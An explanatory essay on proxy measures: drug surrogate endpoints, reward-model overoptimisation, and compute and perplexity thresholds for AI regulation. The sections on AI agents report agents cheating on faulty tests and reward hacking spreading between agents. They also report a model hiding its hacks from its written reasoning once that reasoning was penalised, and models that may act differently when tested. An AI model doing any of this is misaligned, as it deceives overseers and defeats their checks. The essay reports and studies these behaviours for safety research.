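Relapses in multiple sclerosis also did well in a formal test. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* examined whether relapses in the first year could stand in for lasting disability at two years among patients in studies of the drug natalizumab. It used Prentice's criteria and three measures of how much of the drug's effect on disability the relapses captured, and concluded that relapses were a full surrogate. That supports using relapses to judge natalizumab, though another drug could affect disability in other ways. Relapses are also a safer measure than extra heartbeats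 because they are unpleasant in themselves, so a patient who has fewer of them benefits even if the prediction about disability is wrong.

### Approval first, confirmation later

The FDA can grant a drug regular approval based on a surrogate that is known to predict benefit. Since 1992, it has also been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, but the company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA created this route during the AIDS crisis, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit it with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, a very successful leukaemia drug.

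In 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer because it delayed the growth of tumours. Four later trials found no such delay and no gain in survival, partly because the treatment killed some patients. The FDA finished withdrawing the approval in 2011.

A drug can also change the right proxy too little to help patients. Eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, is meant to restore a missing protein. Key FDA staff thought that patients would need at least 10% of the normal level to have a reasonable chance of benefit. The FDA approved the drug in 2016, although it produced less than 1%.

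A 2022 law allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and to withdraw a failed drug faster. The FDA had already become stricter. It withdrew six accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 1999 and 2021, and has withdrawn 25 since.

Three studies from 2025 counted how often accelerated drug approvals were later confirmed. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed accelerated approvals for cancer from 1992 to 2022. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covered 2012 to 2020, so the two samples overlap. The third study, by Liu and others, looked at approvals outside cancer from 2013 to 2024, and AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* summarises its results.

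| Source | Accelerated approvals | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Still undecided | Conversions with evidence of benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 | 102 | 30 | 34 | 34 (longer survival) |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 | 51 | 16 | 23 | 25 (longer survival) |
| AJMC | 50 | 19 | 3 | 28 | 9 (any clinical outcome) |

More than half of the cancer approvals were converted to regular approval, but at most half of those conversions were supported by evidence that patients lived longer. Many confirmatory trials measured another surrogate. Outside cancer, seven of the 19 converted products had used the same surrogate for both the original approval and the conversion. Such trials can confirm that a drug changes the surrogate, but not that the change helps patients.

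A drug may still help patients even if there is no evidence that it extends their lives. In Tibau and colleagues' sample, 35 confirmatory trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of them found an improvement. Trials can also understate a gain in survival, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. In Naci and colleagues' sample, the effect on survival was still unknown for 33 of the 90 approvals.

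The benefits of early access were large but concentrated in a few drugs. Naci and colleagues estimate that it gave about 179,000 Medicare patients 76,000 extra years of life, an average of five months each. Three of the 90 approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. More than half of the patients took drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit. The extra cost to Medicare averaged about $263,000 per year of life gained.

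Drugs that lengthen survival also tend to receive regular approval sooner. In Tibau and colleagues' sample, the median time to approval was 2.2 years for these drugs and 3.7 years for the others, so a long delay is a warning sign.

*Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports a study of 385 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025, only about a quarter of which were accelerated. Trials that chiefly measured survival supported 40% of approvals in 2006–2010 but 18.7% in 2021–2025. Over the same period, the share that relied on how many patients' tumours shrank rose from 10% to 42.6%, although tumour shrinkage predicts survival less well than delayed tumour growth does. In recent years, most approvals that relied on surrogates were regular ones, which do not require the company to run a confirmatory trial.

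## Learned reward scores as a stand-in for what people want

Cancer researchers measure tumours because waiting to see who lives longer takes years. AI developers have a similar problem. They want a chatbot to give answers that people would find useful and true, but asking people to judge every answer would cost too much, so they train a reward model on a limited number of human judgements and use it to score the chatbot's answers. The true variable T is how good an answer is for the person who asked, and the proxy P is the reward model's score.

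The heart drugs encainide and flecainide improved a proxy but did harm in another way. A reward model can fail just because a developer searches too hard for a high score. For example, a computer can write thousands of answers to one question and keep the one with the highest score. That answer may be excellent, or its score may be far too high.

### From paired choices to a score

Developers usually show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that gives a single number. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a predicted choice:

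chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, A's chance is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If people preferred A but the current scores gave it only a 27% chance, training raises A's score relative to B's. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has read.

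The score can depart from T in two ways. First, people may choose an answer that only looks better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Second, the reward model may predict people's choices wrongly, especially for answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were better in all the comparisons it learned from, it may keep scoring longer answers higher even after they become tedious. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

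### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a question, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The reward model scores each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is a decision rule whose cut-off rises with n. The returned answer is typically in the top tenth by P when n is 10 and in the top thousandth when n is 1,000.

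If T and P follow the joint bell curve described at the start, the winner's T is lower than its P but still improves as n grows. Rare, large errors change this. Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right but scores the other one 10 points too high because it overrates some feature, such as a confident tone. Good and bad answers are equally likely to have this feature.

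| Answers to choose from (n) | Chance that at least one is overrated | Winner's average score (P) | Winner's average quality (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 11.5 | 1.5 |

Going from 10 answers to 100 improves the result because the system has more good answers to choose from. With 1,000 answers, the system usually picks an overrated one, which is often no better than average. With 10,000, there are about ten overrated answers and the system picks the best of those, so quality recovers slightly. A developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. Testing the reward model on randomly chosen answers would also reveal little, since the model is right 99.9% of the time.

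The other common method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer adjusts the language model itself in many small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. After enough steps, the model may often write answers that the original would almost never have produced.

### The true score rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured how far developers could push a reward model's score before the answers got worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of its choices. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and checked the results with the gold model. In this experiment, T was the gold score, which they could calculate for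 any answer.

They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how much the probabilities of different answers have changed from the original model's. Under best-of-n selection, an answer that scores higher than a share u of the model's answers becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

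The divergence grows slowly, from 1.4 at n = 10 to 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Writing d for its square root, the researchers fitted these curves to the average gold score R, measured from the original model's average:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d).

The coefficient α describes the early improvement, and β describes how strongly further optimisation lowers the score. Each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n selection would raise the gold score by 0.83 at n = 10 and by 1.00 at its peak, near n = 150. The gain would then fall to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000.

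Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach its peak, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. They looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score.

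Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the error follows a bell curve and is unrelated to T, then each extra point of P raises the expected T by

variance of T ÷ (variance of T + variance of the error),

which is always positive. The researchers blamed the fall mainly on answers far from the training data, where the link between score and quality breaks down, as in the example of length. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

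Larger reward models reduced the problem, with smaller values of β and higher peak gold scores. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

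These results come from models of the GPT-3 generation, which are far weaker than today's. The experiment also used a gold model in place of a person, so it left out any gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

Gao and colleagues varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, but found no clear formula for how the peak depends on it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined this relationship in a larger experiment, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n selection with up to 8,192 answers. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain in the gold score grew in line with √(log M). This formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation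 when the training data recorded the gold model's choices exactly. It still accounted for about 95% after the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the choices, though for the smallest reward model log M fitted about as well.

Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit on the gain, in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

gain in T ≤ σ · √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

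Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The term with K explains why the gold score at first rises with the square root of the divergence, as Gao and colleagues had found. The term with M shows how slowly more comparisons help. If every answer were relevant to every question (p = 1), 500 times as many comparisons would raise this ceiling by only 37%. Like the earlier study, this one used an AI model in place of people. It did not train a language model by reinforcement learning.

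### Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Whether heavy selection does harm depends on how common very large errors are. Write

P = T + error.

A high P can come from a good answer, a large error or some of each, and selecting for a high P tends to pick whichever of these is most common among high scores. A distribution has thin tails if extreme values quickly become very rare, as in a bell curve, and heavy tails if they become rare only slowly, as with individual wealth.

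Suppose an answer has a score of 6, and that its quality T and the error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The score could come from a quality of 3 and an error of 3, or from a quality of 0 and an error of 6. The first combination is about 8,000 times as likely, because one extreme value is much rarer than two fairly unusual values together. Raising the cut-off raises the average quality of the answers that pass it.

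Now suppose that the chance of a large error of size x is proportional to 1/x⁴, which is a power law, while quality still follows a bell curve. At a score of 6, an average answer with an error of 6 is between five and six times as likely as an answer with a quality of 3 and an error of 3. At a score of 12, an average answer with an error of 12 is about 4 million times as likely as one with a quality of 6 and an error of 6, so the highest scores come mostly from error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls this case "catastrophic", meaning that very strong selection eventually does no better than picking at random.

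El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed several such situations mathematically. They asked whether P and T were still correlated among the cases with the highest P. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to zero, making further selection useless, and strong if it becomes negative, making further selection harmful. Except in one worst-case result, they assumed that the error is independent of T.

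| True variable T | Error | What happens to average T as the cut-off on P rises |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | It keeps rising, though the correlation slowly falls towards zero |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Exponential | It rises and then levels off |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Power law | It rises, then falls back to the average without selection |

The negative correlation in the last case comes from a property of power laws. With the 1/x⁴ law, errors above a large value x exceed it by x/2 on average. If the cut-off is 10, answers with T = 0 need an error of at least 10 to pass. Such errors average 15, so the expected score of those that pass is 15. Answers with T = 1 need an error of at least 9 to pass. Those errors average 13.5, so the expected score is 14.5. Among the answers that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

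If a proxy's error may follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest being very cautious about selection. Their rule of thumb allows selecting only about the top half of cases when the proxy's correlation with T is 0.9, and the top 14% when it is 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict for many proxies. When errors are bell-shaped, stricter selection keeps helping. In one of their examples, T also had a power-law tail, though a thinner one than the error, and harm began only when selection reached about one case in 4 million.

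They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. The satisfaction measure underestimated how addictive the content was, but across 100,000 versions of the system it still had a 0.8 correlation with true satisfaction. The version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence about real recommendation systems.

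If the error is independent of T, selecting for a high P cannot make the average T worse than choosing at random. But independence is a strong assumption, because a complicated plan may have both more important effects and larger errors in its score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst-case result shows that if the worst answers have the heaviest-tailed errors, stronger selection can make T fall without limit, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality.

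Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence in two cases. In the first, T and the error follow a joint bell curve and T varies more than the error. For a high cut-off m, the average T of the selected cases is then roughly

m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of T, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. This keeps rising with m, so they call the case benign. The condition that T varies more than the error is important. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and each extra point on the cut-off lowers the average T by a quarter of a point. Even bell-shaped errors can therefore do harm if they are large and worse answers tend to get more generous scores.

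In the second case, T follows an exponential distribution, the error has a power-law tail, and large errors usually occur where T is small. Strong selection then drives T towards zero, its lowest possible value. Surprisingly, T falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, because of how this example links the error to T. The relationship between the error and T can therefore matter as much as the shape of the tail.

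Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for this outcome, in which T goes to its minimum. An independent power-law error sends T back to its average, which is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by theirs.

Neither paper measured the errors of real reward models, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for such measurements. The fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments rules out independent bell-shaped noise as the whole explanation. It does not prove that the errors follow a power law, because the table for best-of-n selection shows a similar fall with errors that never exceed 10 points.

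### Limits on optimisation

A developer can avoid the fall by stopping training near the peak. A common method is a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the language model moves away from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping early. It could keep training from going past the peak, but it did not raise the gold score at any given divergence from the original behaviour. They thought this might depend on their training settings.

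To know when to stop, the developer needs some information about T. The developer can have people judge a sample of answers during training. Another option, suggested by Aouad and colleagues' formula, is to let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, the developer could allow about 2.3 more units of divergence, which is equivalent to choosing from roughly ten times as many answers in best-of-n selection.

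Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model, so that it learns about the kinds of answers the language model now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by

β · d · log k.

Two rounds would add about 0.7βd and four rounds about 1.4βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together. Neither assumption was tested. New comparisons would not remove the ordinary shortfall caused by noise.

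Developers can also combine several reward models, giving an answer a high score only if the models agree or lowering the score where they are uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such methods reduced over-optimisation, though in one of them combining reward models did not eliminate it. Reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

None of these limits is a guarantee. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe an earlier proof that, with heavy-tailed rewards, a language model can always have a very high proxy reward and a small KL penalty while its true reward stays low. It can do this by occasionally giving answers that the proxy wildly overrates, which barely changes its overall behaviour.

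*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study of openly available models, also found an unwelcome effect of a KL penalty. Models trained with the penalty still learned to game the reward, which AI researchers call reward hacking, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty may still have done some good, because misaligned behaviour on other tests was more common without it.

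### Cheating by current AI agents

Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out tasks such as programming by themselves. An agent's code is often accepted if it passes an automatic test, so passing the test is a proxy for working code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies what agents do when the test is wrong.

The agents received programming problems that each had one faulty test. They could honestly report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it, but some cheated by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% cheated in the first round (133 of 408), before they had seen any teammate's work.

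Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in which only the teams were told that any code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, so being in a team was not what started the cheating. Many agents followed the proxy instead of the rule once they were told that the proxy would decide the outcome.

Cheating spread once agents could see one another's results. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's work did little to prevent this, and agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The study covered six leading models and about 20,000 agents in 17 experiments. Its tasks had a deliberately faulty test, so these rates don't measure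 how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Still, the results show that a developer can't treat the errors of agents that share their work as independent.

One way to look for cheating is to read a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. This text sometimes includes mentions of a shortcut the model is taking, so these mentions are a useful proxy for shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any released model.

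Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

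In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. The result resembles the heart drug trial, in which doctors suppressed the warning sign and more patients died, but here the training also made the sign less informative. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

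*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Google likewise reports that Gemini 4 Argon rarely tried to game its grading during training. Such figures depend on how well the tests detect cheating. In Google's small run, counting only open mentions of cheating would have made cheating appear to fall, when the solutions showed that it was rising.

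## Training compute as a stand-in for the danger of an AI model

Regulators want to know whether a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control. Nobody has a fully reliable test for either, and there is no finished model to test until training is over. Laws in Europe and California therefore sort models by training compute, the number of additions and multiplications used to train them. The true variable T is how dangerous the model is, and the proxy P is its training compute.

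More training compute usually produces a more capable model, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Each step adds noise. If the correlation is 0.8 at each step and the two sources of noise are unrelated, the correlation between compute and danger is only 0.64. A rule based on compute would then sort 72% of models correctly, by the bell-curve formula used earlier for splits at the median. These correlations are invented, since nobody has measured the danger of enough models to calculate real ones.

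### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

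Developers choose both numbers before training starts, so they know which class a model will fall into. An outsider who can see a data centre's records can check the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10^25 operations.

Without such records, outsiders can badly misjudge how much compute a model took to train. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some of the most capable models of their time, had each taken less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure covers all stages of training. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed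 that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26. Nesov now thinks that several of them were probably below 10^26, which would make the guess at least three times too high for those models.

### What happens above each threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer may contest this classification, and the Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025. *Beyond Training*, a survey of such laws published in September 2026, treats the Act as the most concrete threshold system now in place.

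California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. National Law Review explains that a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If its revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year, the developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California Assembly describes these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It adds that the law sets no particular standard for the disclosures, so developers mainly have to explain what they do about such risks.

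President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. New York and Illinois have since joined California in passing laws on the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

California's number may not last either. The state's technology department must recommend whether to update its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets all three criteria better than tests of ability do. The California Department of Technology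 stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic disclosed its figures.

### Why a fixed threshold catches less each year

McCandlish's disclosure means that California's threshold now misses some very capable models. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, since Nesov thinks its largest models took more than 10^26 operations to train. But SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

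More efficient training is the main reason. Nesov estimates that methods which became available in 2026 cut the compute needed to train a given model to about a third. This is an informed guess from published charts. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year, and in just over two years it would fall below the EU's threshold as well.

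Measuring this trend properly requires separating the effect of better methods from that of more training compute. Epoch AI, a research group, does so by combining models' scores on its index of ability with data on their training compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That figure does not separate the two effects, so it overstates the gain at any fixed number of operations. The speed-up roughly coincided with a shift towards reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of ability to a model that has already finished most of its training.

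A developer can also copy a stronger model's abilities by training a smaller model on its answers. Suppose the stronger model took 10^26 operations to train. Training a copy with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10^24. The copy may be able to do much of what the larger model can, but a threshold that counts only the copy's own training compute will miss it.

A model can give better answers if it uses more computation on each one. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses 1.4 × 10^16 operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. That is tiny compared with training, but a billion such answers take 1.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice what the model's training took. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold counts this kind of computation.

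Supporters and critics largely agree about these weaknesses but disagree about how much they matter. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast for such thresholds to work. The legal research institute LawAI, in its comments *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), defends numerical thresholds because they keep a law narrow, but warns that compute thresholds can easily become obsolete. In related comments, LawAI notes that a threshold can burden harmless models while missing dangerous ones. Yearly reviews help with the missed models, but lowering the threshold to cover efficient models also covers more wasteful, harmless ones.

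### A limit based on predicting text

OpenAI has proposed a measure that reflects more efficient training. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

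Perplexity is calculated from a model's loss in pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^loss. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. With a probability of one quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4.

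A better training method lowers perplexity even if the number of operations stays the same. For this reason, a staff member of the evaluation group METR called perplexity a much better measure than compute alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Developers' figures for loss per token are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 140. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.08 and 0.70. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, reports that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would appear closer to a limit that ignored this difference. An auditor could solve this problem fairly easily by giving every model the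 same text and dividing the total loss by the number of words.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more serious objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that it makes a poor limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan gives for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

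| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, though their scores rose from 130 to 140. A safety limit requires a measure that shows when a model's ability is limited. Kaplan concludes that a high loss does not show this, though a low loss does show that a model has at least a certain level of ability.

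If the limit keeps developers from improving pretraining, they could put more effort into reinforcement learning. As in the shipyard's multitask problem, effort would move to whatever the rule leaves out. Kaplan worries that the resulting models could be less safe. Reinforcement learning is also the stage in which models learn to game their rewards.

Perplexity is easy to game as well. Suppose a developer makes a model halve the probability of every token and give the other half to a meaningless symbol. Its loss rises by 0.69 and its perplexity doubles, but deleting the symbol restores the original model exactly. An auditor would notice such a crude trick. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a similar example, a model that never writes the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity. They expect auditors to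 have more trouble with subtle cases, such as a developer that starts training its models to do something other than predict the next token. Manheim still thinks perplexity would be harder to game than most of the alternatives.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods they were not allowed to use, so models' abilities could jump if the limit were relaxed or one developer broke it. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and a flawed standard can be improved. That is a reasonable defence if somebody enforces and revises the standard. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the announcement of 30 November does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer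 that broke it.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a score for the finished model's ability, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measurements reflect danger more directly than perplexity does, but they cost more and are easier to dispute.

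### Schauer's defence of crude rules

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why a society might keep a rule it knows is wrong in many cases. One of his examples is a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy customers. The ban is over-inclusive, since it keeps out quiet dogs, and under-inclusive, since it lets in noisy people. The owner could instead tell the doorman to turn away anyone or anything annoying. But the doorman would also make mistakes, so the fair comparison is between his mistakes and the rule's. He might also take longer, favour friends and leave customers unsure whether they would get in.

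In numbers, and counting all errors as equally bad, the rule is better if

(rule's error rate − judgement's error rate) × cost of an error < extra cost of judging each case.

Suppose a rule is wrong in 20% of cases and individual judgement in 10%, and judging a case costs $10 more than applying the rule. The rule is better if the average error costs less than $100. That is probably true of errors about dogs, but it is not true of errors about an AI model that could cause a billion dollars of damage, so a compute threshold cannot be defended only on the grounds that it is cheaper to apply.

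Judging a large model individually costs little compared with training it. With the chips described above, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. A $1 million examination would add less than 1%. The same examination would be a heavier burden for a small developer whose model cost $2 million to train, which is a good reason not to examine every model.

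Bias is a better reason to prefer a rule. A developer testing its own model wants a reassuring result, and a regulator that judges each model by impression may yield to lobbying. Models can distort tests too. Pachocki expects future models to become better at recognising when they are being evaluated, so they may behave well only during the test. A model cannot change the count of operations used to train it by behaving well, although a developer can misreport the count. Independent testers would reduce the developer's bias but would not stop models from recognising tests.

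Predictability is probably the strongest argument for a compute threshold. A developer can calculate its training compute before it spends any money, but it cannot be sure how a panel of experts will judge a model that does not exist yet. However, a developer can also plan a model that uses 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay just below the threshold in California's law. It gains little by doing so, since the law mainly requires disclosure, but it would gain much more if the law banned the release of models above the threshold.

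Schauer's argument also depends on knowing roughly how a rule goes wrong. The restaurant knows what mistakes its ban makes, and they stay much the same from year to year. Any fixed compute threshold misses more as training methods improve, but regulators did not know how much more. Until December, outsiders thought that some models had crossed California's threshold when they had not. A legislature can reasonably accept a threshold that it knows misses one capable model in ten, but not one whose error rate only the developers can estimate.

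The argument for compute is therefore strongest on bias and predictability, and weaker on cost and known errors. It would be stronger if developers had to report the training compute of all their large models, including those below the threshold, because regulators could then see what the rule misses.

### Choosing which models to examine

A regulator can combine a rule with individual judgement by using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, then examining those models directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one of the main analyses in favour of the approach, discusses compute as an initial filter. *Beyond Training* also calls compute a useful pre-screen for potentially capable models, but says that it cannot govern what happens after training.

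The two kinds of error then have very different costs. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary examination. If it misses a dangerous one, nobody looks at it at all. An examination is worth its price whenever

chance that it prevents a disaster > cost of the examination ÷ cost of the disaster.

If examining a model costs $1 million, a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion disaster is enough to justify it. That is the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic in California. Regulators therefore have reason to set the compute threshold for examinations low and accept many false alarms, but not to set an equally low limit on which models developers may build, because a false alarm would then stop a useful and harmless model.

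Developers also have less reason to game a filter that selects models for examination than a limit that bans them. A company will not spend $10 million redesigning its model to avoid a $1 million examination, but it might to avoid a ban. Perplexity would likewise work better as one of several grounds for examining a model than as the limit itself.

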